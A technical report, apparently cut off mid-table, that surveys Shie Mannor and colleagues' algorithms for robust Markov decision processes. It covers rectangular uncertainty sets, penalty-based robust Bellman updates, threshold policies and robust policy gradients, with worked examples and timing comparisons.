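# Shie Mannor's scalable algorithms for robust Markov decision processes

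## What is a robust Markov decision process, and why is it costly to solve?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. At each step, a decision maker observes a state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Ordinary planning assumes those probabilities are known. A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones, and its solution is the policy (the rule for picking actions) that does best under the worst model in the set. The worst model depends on the policy, so a planning algorithm has to search for it repeatedly, and the search takes a lot of computation.

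Shie Mannor, of the Technion in Israel and NVIDIA Research, has worked on reducing this computation with several groups of co-authors, mainly Aviv Tamar, Huan Xu, Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist, Navdeep Kumar, Kfir Levy and Kaixin Wang. This report covers a 2014 paper on function approximation, work from 2021 and 2022 on regularization, and Kumar, Derman and colleagues' *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

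### From ordinary to robust planning

An MDP has S states and A actions, both finite. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s,a), and the transition kernel P gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy's return is its expected total discounted reward, and its value function v gives this total for each starting state.

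Dynamic programming finds the best policy by repeating the Bellman update, which revises the value of each state using the current values of its successors:

v(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so the values converge. The maximizing actions then form an optimal policy. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not depend on the past.

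The transition probabilities P have to be estimated, often from a short record of observed transitions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in P. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, cite a 2007 paper by Mannor and others in which small changes in the parameters significantly reduced the expected reward.

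The robust objective is therefore

max over π of ( min over (P,R) in U of the return of π under (P,R) )

where U is the uncertainty set. It usually surrounds a nominal model, the best single estimate of the kernel and rewards. A common choice is an ℓp ball, which contains every model within a given radius of the nominal one, with distance measured in the p-norm: the sum of absolute differences for p = 1, ordinary Euclidean distance for p = 2, the largest single difference for p = ∞. The guarantee is easy to state. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true kernel, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its computed worst-case return or more.

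The robust Bellman update is the ordinary update, but it computes the expected next-state value under the worst model in U. Finding that worst case is a minimization over U, called the inner problem.

### Rectangular sets, and why a coin toss can be optimal

Updating state by state makes sense only if the worst kernels for the separate states can be combined into one kernel in U. Rectangularity is the assumption that they can. It has a stronger and a weaker form, and one of Grand-Clément's examples, which can be solved by hand, shows the difference.

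From a start state, each action leads either to a good state, which pays 1, or to a bad state, which pays nothing. Both states lead back to the start. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. This uncertainty set is s-rectangular, meaning that the worst case is chosen separately for each state but jointly for the actions in that state, because p determines the probabilities for both actions. Always picking action 1 earns nothing if p = 0, as does always picking action 2 if p = 1. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees a return of about 2.37, and no policy guarantees more.

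If the actions instead have separate unknowns, p₁ and p₂, each free to range from 0 to 1, the set becomes (s,a)-rectangular, with an independent worst case for every state and action. Both actions then lead to the bad state in the worst case, so every policy guarantees exactly zero and flipping the coin does not help.

In general, under (s,a)-rectangularity each action has a single worst-case score that doesn't depend on how often the policy picks it, so taking the action with the highest score is as good as any mixture. Under s-rectangularity the worst kernel changes with the mixture, and the update becomes a small zero-sum game between the decision maker and an imagined adversary who picks the kernel. Ou and Bi (2024), in the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain that the adversary sees the action before choosing the probabilities in the (s,a) case but must commit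 to them beforehand in the s case, so the decision maker can gain by randomizing.

Convexity of the uncertainty set also matters. Suppose p can only be 0 or 1. A policy with memory can learn p from the first trip and reach the good state on every later trip, which guarantees a return of about 4.29 at γ = 0.9. If p can also take the values in between, memory no longer helps, because the adversary can set p = ½ and earlier trips then give no useful information. For closed, convex, s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément proves that some policy without memory is optimal, though it may have to randomize.

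Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe two states that share one unknown distribution over next states, as might happen if the same factor affected both. The smallest s-rectangular set containing this model also contains kernels in which the two distributions differ, and the robust policy has to guard against those too.

However, keeping the link between states makes the problem hard to solve. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) is a standard reference for the hardness of the general problem. A short proof in Grand-Clément's notes, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with any network of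 n nodes joined by one-way links. Each node becomes a state with a single action, and only the starting node gives a reward, which is 1. U contains every kernel that uses only existing links and under which the probabilities into each node sum to 1, as do the probabilities out of it.

The worst kernel delays the return to the start the most. The inflow condition keeps the average delay to at most n steps, so the discounted return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). It equals this bound only if the network has a cycle that visits every node exactly once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The inflow condition makes the problem hard because it links the transition probabilities out of different states, which rectangularity does not allow.

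The problem can be hard even when the uncertainty set is small. In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) constructed instances with only two kernels in which it is NP-hard to find the best non-randomized policy that depends only on the current state and time.

### Where the computing time goes

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable, but solving it still takes a lot of computation, partly because of the inner problem. With 100 states and 20 actions, an ordinary sweep of Bellman updates takes about S²A = 200,000 multiplications. An (s,a)-rectangular robust sweep solves 2,000 minimizations, each over 100 probabilities. An s-rectangular sweep has only 100 inner problems, but each involves 2,000 probabilities at once, along with the mixture over 20 actions.

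How much computation a minimization takes depends heavily on the shape of the set. For L∞ balls (ℓp balls with p = ∞), Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues compare two methods in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026). A linear-programming solver needs on the order of n^3.5·L operations for n states and L bits of input precision. At n = 100, that is ten million operations per minimization, multiplied by L. A specialised routine, the homotopy method, sorts the next states by value and shifts probability from the best ones to the worst until it reaches the limits of the ball. It needs on the order of n log n operations, or several hundred at n = 100. For sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, Nilim and El Ghaoui reported in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*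 (2003) that robustness adds practically no computation.

It is severe for a planner who relies on a general convex solver. Kumar and colleagues tabulate the cost of one gradient update, a small change to the policy in the direction of higher return, computed to a tolerance ε:

| Uncertainty set | Cost of one update | Multiple of the non-robust cost at S = 100, A = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one known model) | S²A log(1/ε) | 1 |
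| (s,a)-rectangular, convex | S⁴A log(1/ε) | 10,000 |
| s-rectangular, convex | S⁴A³ log(1/ε) | 4,000,000 |
| Non-rectangular, convex | NP-hard | none |

The last column is calculated from the formulas, which omit constants and logarithmic factors in S and A, so it indicates rough scale, not running time. The two middle rows are a reasonable baseline for an arbitrary convex set, but they overstate the computation needed for an L∞ ball, where the homotopy method is available. Mannor's papers from 2021 onward concentrate on ℓp balls, where a penalty can replace the inner problem and the gradient has a closed form.

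A large number of states also makes the problem hard to solve, with or without robustness. A warehouse with ten products and ten possible stock levels for each has ten billion states. Sweeping repeatedly through a table that size is impractical, even if the inner problem can be solved quickly. Mannor's 2014 paper with Tamar and Xu addresses this difficulty by computing approximate values from a limited number of features of each state.

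### Exact solutions: the results of 2026

Repeated sweeps only approach the optimal values. Whether an efficient algorithm could find them exactly when the uncertainty set is an L∞ ball remained open until January 2026, when Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues resolved the question. An earlier paper had claimed a polynomial-time bound, but they point out that its argument converted the robust MDP into a game with one action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and an L∞ ball can have exponentially many corners.

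Their theorem concerns robust policy iteration, which alternates between finding the worst-case values of the current policy and switching, in each state, to the action that looks best under those values. An inner loop finds the worst-case values by improving the adversary's kernel step by step. They proved that the whole procedure is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the input probabilities have. The theorem covers only (s,a)-rectangular sets in which each piece is an L∞ ball around a nominal distribution, and it requires the discount factor to be a fixed constant rather than part of the input.

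In May 2026, a follow-up by Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to L1 balls and tightened the bounds. For n states and m actions, the outer loop takes on the order of nm rounds, and each call to the inner loop takes on the order of n³ log² n, down from n⁴ log² n in January. These bounds treat the discount factor γ as fixed. The outer bound also carries a factor of log(1 − γ)/log γ, which is about 22 at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99. Both are worst-case bounds and a poor guide to typical running time. For whole-number p above 1, which includes the Euclidean ball, the paper shows that deciding whether the exact value passes a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of p-th roots does. For square roots, the complexity of that problem has been open since 1976, but this difficulty does not affect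 computing approximate values.

By October, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) had added interval sets, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls (which measure distance by how much probability moves between states and how far). The paper also gives a single linear program that yields the exact optimal value and policies, again for (s,a)-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor. For s-rectangular sets, it gives an instance with rational data whose only optimal policy has irrational probabilities, so a linear program with rational data cannot produce that policy in the same way.

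### Policy gradients in an ordinary MDP

Policy gradient methods, which dominate practical reinforcement learning, improve a policy in small steps instead of solving for the best action in every state. Each step depends on two quantities. Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The visitation frequency d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. As a row vector, d equals μᵀ(I − γP^π)⁻¹, where μ is the distribution of starting states, I is the identity matrix and P^π is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy. By the policy gradient theorem, the derivative of the return with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)·Q(s,a), so a change of action matters most where the action is good and the state is visited often. In the two-action example with p known to be 0.8 and γ = 0.9, d at the start state is 1/(1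 − γ²), about 5.26, and action 1 beats action 2 by 0.54 in Q. Moving probability from action 2 to action 1 therefore raises the return at a rate of about 2.84, which matches the result of differentiating the return directly. After each step, the algorithm projects the result back onto valid probabilities. An ordinary learner can estimate both quantities by running the policy and recording what happens. Runs in the nominal model aren't enough for a worst-case return, because the policy may visit states with different frequencies under the worst kernel.

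## How can a penalty replace the search for the worst case?

The inner problem minimizes a linear function over the uncertainty set. When the set is a ball, the minimum has a simple formula, so a planner can subtract a penalty instead of searching for the worst case. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) derived this penalty first for uncertain rewards and then for uncertain transitions in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*.

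### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the planner knows the transition kernel but not the rewards. In state s, the vector of A rewards can differ from the nominal one by any vector of Euclidean length up to α. Let π_s be the vector of action probabilities in s, and ‖π_s‖ its Euclidean length. The worst change has length α and points in the opposite direction to π_s, which lowers the expected immediate reward by α‖π_s‖. For a fixed policy, the robust Bellman update is therefore the ordinary update minus α‖π_s‖.

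A deterministic policy has ‖π_s‖ = 1 and loses the full α. A policy that picks uniformly among 20 actions has ‖π_s‖ = 1/√20 and loses only 0.22α, because the adversary has to spread the same budget over 20 rewards.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already subtracted some function of the policy to stabilize learning or encourage exploration, which is called policy regularization. Derman and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to planning against uncertain rewards. The equivalence is less useful for some regularizers, such as entropy regularization, which gives a bonus to random policies. The matching uncertainty set changes with the policy, and in it the reward of action a rises by at least ln(1/π(a|s)). No reward in the set is below the nominal one, so the equivalence gives no guarantee about rewards that turn out lower than estimated.

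When only the rewards are uncertain and they lie in a ball, the gradient of the worst-case return depends on visitation frequencies only in the nominal model, so a learner can estimate the gradient by running the policy in that model. Derman and colleagues could not extend this approach to uncertain transitions because the penalty then depends on the value function, which changes with the policy.

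### Uncertain transitions

Now let the transition probabilities out of state s change too, by a table of numbers (one for each action and next state) of Euclidean length up to β. The same argument gives a second penalty, and the update for a fixed policy becomes

v(s) ← Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] − (α + γβ‖v‖) ‖π_s‖

where R and P are the nominal rewards and kernel. Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularized MDP, since the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. They solve it with a form of policy iteration that applies this update a few times and then improves the policy. The improvement step projects a vector onto the valid action probabilities, which takes time proportional to A. For (s,a)-rectangular sets even the projection is unnecessary, and the planner just picks the action with the best penalized score.

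The dependence on ‖v‖ has a price. An error in v now enters the update twice, so repeated updates might not converge. The convergence proof requires

β ≤ (1 − γ − ε) / (γ√S)

for some ε > 0, and each sweep then multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − ε. With γ = 0.99 and S = 100, β can be at most about 0.001. That lets the adversary move roughly 0.0007 of probability from one next state to another. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, it takes about half a million observations to bring the standard error of the estimate down to that size. Convergence also slows well before the limit: at half the permitted radius, the bound on the number of sweeps is already twice that of the ordinary MDP. An ℓ1 ball is less restrictive, because the factor √S disappears and the limit rises to about 0.01.

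The proof that the resulting policy is optimal needs a further limit on β. Derman and colleagues state this limit as a minimum over pairs of unit vectors and call its meaning unclear. It equals the smallest nominal transition probability out of the state, because the minimum occurs when each vector picks out a single entry of the table. The limit is therefore zero if any next state is impossible, as is normal in a grid where each move reaches only a neighbouring cell. The theorem allows no transition uncertainty in such a grid, though the algorithm may still work there.

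Derman and colleagues timed their method on a 5×5 grid with an (s,a)-rectangular set:

| Task | Ordinary | Regularized | Robust, with an optimization solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy, one evaluation update per improvement | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Find the best policy, four evaluation updates per improvement | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |

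Regularized and robust evaluation gave the same values, as the theorem implies, and the regularized version was 2,740 times faster. Much of that gap comes from a slow baseline. The robust planner in the second row needed 67 iterations of about 1.8 seconds each for a problem with only 25 states.

### Making the probabilities sum to one

The 2021 uncertainty set doesn't require the changes to a probability distribution to cancel out, so it contains "kernels" whose probabilities sum to more or less than 1. In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) called this unrealistic and required the changes to sum to zero over the next states.

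This requirement alters the penalty. If the changes sum to zero, adding the same constant to every value makes no difference to the adversary. The planner can therefore subtract any constant ω from v before bounding the loss, and the best choice of ω gives the tightest bound. The result is the q-variance:

κ_q(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an ℓp ball

The penalty depends on how much the values differ between states. For an ℓ1 ball, this spread is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For an ℓ2 ball it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean, and for an ℓ∞ ball it is the summed distance from the median. Other norms require a binary search for the central value ω.

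For (s,a)-rectangular ℓp balls, the robust update is

v(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s,a) − α − γβκ_q(v) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

where α and β may differ between states and actions. A sweep computes κ_q(v) once and uses it everywhere, so for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls the total work stays on the order of S²A, as in an ordinary MDP.

If the radii α and β are the same for all states and actions, the formula gives every action the same penalty. Subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers every value equally and doesn't change which actions are best, so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy. An (s,a)-rectangular penalty of this kind affects behaviour only where the radii differ, for example because the data cover some actions better than others.

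### A worked example

For example, if three next states have values 10, 6 and 2, their mean is 6 and κ₂ = √(16 + 0 + 16) = 5.66. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.66 = 0.509. The 2021 formula would use ‖v‖ = 11.83 and give a penalty of 1.065. Adding 100 to all three values would raise ‖v‖ to about 184 and leave κ₂ unchanged.

Suppose the nominal probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The adversary moves 0.071 of probability from the best state to the worst, which gives (0.429, 0.3, 0.271). The expected value falls from 7.2 to 6.634, and the discounted loss is 0.509, which equals the penalty.

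Now suppose the nominal probabilities are (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). The same move would give the best state a probability of −0.021, so the worst valid distribution is instead (0, 0.319, 0.681), and the true loss is 0.471. The penalty is still 0.509, about 8% too high. If the nominal distribution is (0, 0, 1), the system is already certain to reach the worst state, so the true loss is zero, but the penalty is still 0.509.

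Kumar and colleagues treat transitions with probability exactly zero as forbidden, so the adversary cannot make them possible. They compute κ over only the remaining next states, which reduces the penalty to zero in the last case. This doesn't help with the 0.05, because it is positive.

A ball that allows negative probabilities still includes every valid kernel within its radius, so the penalty can overstate the loss but never understate it. The computed return is therefore still a valid guarantee, though it may be lower than necessary, and the policy may be more cautious than the best one for the set of valid kernels.

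### Threshold policies

For s-rectangular balls, the adversary splits one budget among the actions, and the penalty becomes σ‖π_s‖_q, with σ = α + γβκ_q(v). Evaluating a fixed policy is as easy as before. Improving it is harder, because the planner has to balance a high expected value against spreading probability across actions.

Kumar and colleagues solved this trade-off. Let Q(s,a) be the ordinary score of each action under the nominal model. The new value of the state is the number x that satisfies

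Σₐ ( Q(s,a) − x )ᵖ = σᵖ, summing only over actions with Q(s,a) ≥ x

The left side falls as x rises, so a binary search finds x. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls, the planner can instead sort the actions and compute x exactly. For ℓ∞ balls, x is the highest score minus σ.

The best policy then takes action a with probability proportional to (Q(s,a) − x)ᵖ⁻¹ and never takes an action whose Q-value is below x. Kumar and colleagues call this a threshold policy. The softmax policies that entropy regularization produces instead give every action some probability, even the worst.

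With scores of 5, 4 and 1 and σ = 2, the three main balls give different answers:

| Ball | State value x | Action probabilities | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Equal shares for the top actions |
| ℓ2 | 3.18 | 0.69, 0.31, 0 | Shares proportional to Q − x |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | Best action only |

In the ℓ1 row, the penalty is twice the largest action probability. Playing only the first action gives 5 − 2 = 3. Splitting evenly between the top two gives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and splitting evenly among all three gives 3.33 − 0.67 = 2.67. Under an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary can damage every action by the full amount at once, so spreading probability across actions gains nothing.

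### How fast is it?

Kumar and colleagues timed value iteration on randomly generated MDPs and divided by the time for the non-robust version. The table shows their results for ℓ1 balls:

| States, actions | (s,a)-rectangular, penalty | (s,a)-rectangular, linear programming | s-rectangular, penalty | s-rectangular, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1.7 | 1,438 | 1.4 | 72,625 |
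| 30, 10 | 1.3 | 6,616 | 1.5 | 629,890 |
| 50, 10 | 1.5 | 6,622 | 1.2 | 4,904,004 |
| 100, 20 | 1.4 | 16,714 | 1.1 | not reported |

The penalty method barely slows planning down unless the ball needs a binary search. With an s-rectangular ℓ10 ball, which does need one, planning took 33 to 78 times as long as the non-robust version.

The figure of 4.9 million is a poor measure of the progress made because the baseline used general-purpose routines from SciPy, a Python library, and for s-rectangular sets it nested one numerical optimization inside another. Faster specialised solvers for ℓ1 sets already existed. In a later version of the work, *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare their method with one of these solvers, but only on theoretical complexity. They still compare running times only with linear programming.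 Ignoring logarithmic factors, the specialised solver needs on the order of S³A operations per sweep and the penalty needs S²A. At 100 states the difference is a factor of 100, far below the ratios in the table.

### The relaxation and the exact alternative

In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) accept that the 2021 method is almost as fast as ordinary planning, but object that it can produce conservative policies because its worst-case "probabilities" may be negative and may not sum to 1. They also describe the 2023 policy gradient method of Kumar, Derman and others as solving a relaxation, an easier problem with some of the constraints removed. The 2022 sum-to-zero condition ensures that the probabilities sum to 1, but they can still be negative, as the worked example shows.

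In both the 2022 and 2024 papers, Kumar and colleagues defend the penalty by assuming that the radius is small enough for every kernel in the set to be valid. Under that assumption there is no relaxation, and the penalty is exact. The earlier bound on β is also unnecessary, because a valid robust update always shrinks errors by the factor γ and so needs no separate convergence condition. In *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) present the removal of that bound as an advance over the 2021 paper.

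However, the "small enough" requirement is strict. An ℓ2 ball of radius β lets the adversary cut a single probability by almost β, and an ℓ1 ball lets it cut one by β/2. The smallest positive probability in the nominal model therefore limits the radius. Kumar and colleagues' experiments don't meet this condition. The 2024 paper gives a radius of 0.1 for all states and actions. With 50 possible next states, at least one has a probability of 0.02 or less, and an ℓ1 adversary can cut it by 0.05, which would make it negative. The reported running times are therefore for the relaxed problem, but they are still informative because evaluating the formula takes equally long either way.

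Ho and colleagues avoid the relaxation by searching for the value of each state. They guess a value x. For each action, they find the smallest change to the nominal probabilities that gives a valid distribution and brings the action's expected value down to x. If these changes together fit within the adversary's budget, the true value is at most x, so the next guess is lower. Otherwise, the next guess is higher.

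The threshold equation has the same structure. It finds the x at which lowering the value of every better action to x uses up the whole budget, but it assumes that each unit of loss always uses 1/(γκ_q(v)) of the budget. Each further unit actually uses more once some probability reaches zero. In the worked example, the adversary can cause a loss of only 0.471 with a budget of 0.1, while the fixed rate gives 0.509.

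Getting the price right costs surprisingly little for some sets. These are the operations per sweep for s-rectangular sets, leaving out a logarithmic factor for the accuracy of the exact search:

| Uncertainty set | Penalty | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | S²A + SA log A | S²A log S |
| ℓ2 ball | S²A + SA log A | S³A |
| Kullback-Leibler | not covered | S²A log A |

For ℓ1 balls, the exact method is a factor of S faster than the specialised solver in the 2024 comparison, which removes most of the penalty's speed advantage. The exact method also allows a different weight for each next state. Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning in an ordinary MDP. For ℓ2 balls, however, exactness still multiplies the work by about S, which is a good reason to accept the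 relaxation when there are thousands of states.

The penalty is also useful to a learner that has no table of nominal probabilities. The exact method requires every entry of that table, whereas the penalty requires only κ_q(v), which the learner can estimate as it goes. For an ℓ1 ball, it can use the highest and lowest values seen so far, and for an ℓ2 ball, a running mean and mean square. Kumar and colleagues made this argument in 2022, saying that the specialised solvers of the time could not be extended to online learning. They outline a learning algorithm of this kind for s-rectangular sets, but their timing experiments assume that the planner knows the nominal model.

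## How is the gradient of worst-case performance computed, and does following it find the best policy?

The gradient of the worst-case return has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, but its visitation frequencies and Q-values must be computed under the worst kernel, which changes with the policy. In their 2023 policy gradient paper, Kumar and colleagues derived formulas for these frequencies and Q-values when the uncertainty set is a rectangular ℓp ball, so the planner doesn't have to search for the worst kernel. Earlier formulas covered only uncertain rewards, or sets in which an arbitrary kernel replaces the nominal one with a fixed probability.

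### The worst kernel

The method starts from the robust value function v of the current policy, which the penalized Bellman update computes. Centring v on ω, the constant that defines its q-variance κ_q(v), and rescaling it gives a vector u:

u(s) = sign(v(s) − ω) · ( |v(s) − ω| / κ_q(v) )^(q−1)

The vector u has entries that sum to zero and a p-norm of 1. For an ℓ2 ball, u is v minus its mean, divided by κ₂(v). For an ℓ1 ball, u is ½ at the best state, −½ at the worst and zero elsewhere.

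For an (s,a)-rectangular ball, the worst kernel is

P_worst(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) − β(s,a) u(s′)

Each action becomes less likely to lead to high-value states and more likely to lead to low-value ones. The pattern of the change is the same for every state and action, and only its size β(s,a) varies. In the earlier example with values 10, 6 and 2, u is (0.707, 0, −0.707).

For an s-rectangular ball, β(s) · (π(a|s)/‖π_s‖_q)^(q−1) replaces β(s,a). The adversary then puts more of its budget on the actions the policy uses most. As with the penalty, some of the resulting "probabilities" can be negative unless the radius is small.

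### From nominal visits to worst-case visits

Averaging over the policy's actions gives the matrix of state-to-state probabilities:

P_worst^π = P^π − b uᵀ

Here b(s) is the policy's average radius in state s, Σₐ π(a|s)β(s,a), or β(s)‖π_s‖_q in the s-rectangular case. Every row of the change is a multiple of u, so the change has rank one. This is useful because visitation frequencies depend on the inverse of I − γP^π, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse after a rank-one change in terms of the old one. The worst-case visitation frequencies are

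d_worst = d − c, where c = γ⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨d_u, b⟩) · d_u and d_u = uᵀ(I − γP^π)⁻¹

The angle brackets stand for a sum of products over states. Everything on the right is based on the nominal kernel except u, which comes from the robust values. The vector d_u gives the visitation frequencies as if u were the distribution of starting states. It adds visits after starting in high-value states and subtracts visits after starting in low-value ones. The correction c is therefore positive for states that the policy reaches mainly from high-value states, and the policy visits those states less under the worst kernel.

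For an (s,a)-rectangular ball, the robust Q-value Q_worst(s,a) is the nominal score minus the penalty (α(s,a) + γβ(s,a)κ_q(v)), both computed with the robust value function v. This is the same penalized score that appears in the robust update.

In the s-rectangular case, the penalty is (α(s) + γβ(s)κ_q(v)) · (π(a|s)/‖π_s‖_q)^(q−1). The derivative of the worst-case return with respect to π(a|s) is then

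(d(s) − c(s)) · Q_worst(s,a)

Kumar and colleagues call the gradient of worst-case performance the robust policy gradient (RPG). Computing it takes on the order of S²A log(1/ε) operations, the same order as for an ordinary gradient.

### A two-state example

A small example has two states and one action, with γ = 0.5 and all nominal transition probabilities equal to 0.5. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and every run starts in state 1. The nominal visitation frequencies are d = (1.5, 0.5), so the nominal return is 1.5.

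Let the set be an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1. State 1 has the higher value, so u = (0.707, −0.707), and d_u comes to (0.707, −0.707) as well. The radius is the same in both states, which makes ⟨d_u, b⟩ zero and the denominator 1. Since ⟨d, b⟩ = 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2, the correction is 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.707, −0.707) = (0.071, −0.071), and

d_worst = (1.429, 0.571)

A direct calculation gives the same result. Under the worst kernel, both states lead to state 1 with probability 0.429 and to state 2 with probability 0.571. The discount factors after the first step (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ...) add up to 1, so state 1 gets 1 + 0.429 = 1.429 discounted visits and state 2 gets 0.571. The worst-case return is 1.429.

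The example has only one action, so there is no policy to improve. Without the correction, though, the gradient would use nominal visits and give state 2 a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.571, which is 12% too low.

### How fast is it, and are the policies any good?

Kumar and colleagues timed gradient updates on randomly generated MDPs with ℓ1 balls. The table shows multiples of the time for an ordinary gradient:

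| States, actions | (s,a)-rectangular, RPG | (s,a)-rectangular, linear programming | s-rectangular, RPG | s-rectangular, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1.4 | 326 | 1.4 | 77 |
| 30, 10 | 1.4 | 351 | 1.4 | 109 |
| 50, 10 | 1.4 | 408 | 1.4 | 159 |
| 100, 20 | 1.5 | 469 | 1.3 | 268 |
| 500, 50 | 1.3 | 925 | 1.3 | 5,343 |

For balls that need a binary search, computing the worst-case gradient took nearly 5 times as long as an ordinary gradient with 10 states, but only 1.7 times as long with 500.

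The s-rectangular linear-programming version scales worse than the (s,a)-rectangular one. From the smallest problem to the largest in the table, the s-rectangular figure rises 69-fold and the (s,a)-rectangular figure only 2.8-fold. The paper's main text wrongly says that the s-rectangular version scales much better, but the appendix correctly says that it eventually becomes the slower of the two. Kumar and colleagues suspect that SciPy processes large programs in parallel, which would explain the s-rectangular version's early lead.

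Nearly all of the linear-programming time goes into computing the robust value function, and the appendix describes the later steps as negligible. The table therefore mostly measures the speed of the 2022 penalty rather than the new gradient formula. A planner with a full table of transition probabilities wouldn't need the rank-one formula, because it could write down the worst kernel from u and compute the visitation frequencies directly, also in about S²A operations.

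The experiments in the appendix measure only running times and don't compare the policies' returns under the nominal or the worst kernel. Such a comparison would have been uninformative about uncertain transitions, because the transition radius was only 0.01/(SA), or 0.0000004 for the largest problem.

### Why the correction is hard to estimate from samples

The rank-one formula should matter most when a learner can only sample from the nominal kernel. Kumar and colleagues state in the abstract that RPG can be estimated from data with the same time complexity as an ordinary gradient, but they concede later in the paper that it is unclear how to get an unbiased estimate of the correction without a model.

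A learner estimates d by running the policy from the usual starting states. Estimating d_u the same way would require drawing starting states from u, which has negative entries and changes with the policy. With a simulator that can start anywhere, the learner can instead run the policy from high-value states and from low-value ones and take the difference, but a robot in a warehouse usually can't be started in arbitrary states. The correction also divides one noisy estimate by another, which introduces bias. Kumar and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which reweights runs recorded under other conditions, but they leave controlling its bias and variance to future work. A later method from Mannor's group samples from an estimated worst kernel instead.

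Leaving out the correction may do little harm if the policy has separate probabilities for each state. The factor d(s) − c(s) then only sets the step size in state s. Replacing it with d(s) changes how fast the policy improves in each state but not where it stops improving, provided both factors are positive everywhere. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't extend to neural networks, where states share parameters and these factors also affect the direction of the step.

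### Does the gradient lead to the best policy?

The return is not a concave function of the policy, so a gradient method might stop at a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall. In an ordinary MDP, this can't happen if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The reason is a property called gradient dominance, which means that any policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of the improvement its gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts no improvement, the policy is therefore optimal.

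For the robust case, the 2023 paper relied on two earlier guarantees. *First-Order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Zhao and Lan, 2022) covered (s,a)-rectangular sets. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) claimed convergence for general uncertainty sets in O(1/ε⁴) updates.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, April 2026) refuted the general claim. It traced the error to a chain of inequalities in which a nonnegative quantity is at most a nonpositive one, which holds only at policies that are already optimal. Kitamura had made the same general claim in 2025 with other co-authors, and the new paper corrects that proof too.

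The counterexample has two possible transition kernels, two ordinary states (1 and 2), and a third state that incurs a cost of 1 on each visit. The aim is to minimize the worst-case discounted cost, with discount factor γ = 0.9. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and in the costly state with probability 0.1.

| From | Action | Next state, kernel A | Next state, kernel B |
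|---|---|---|---|
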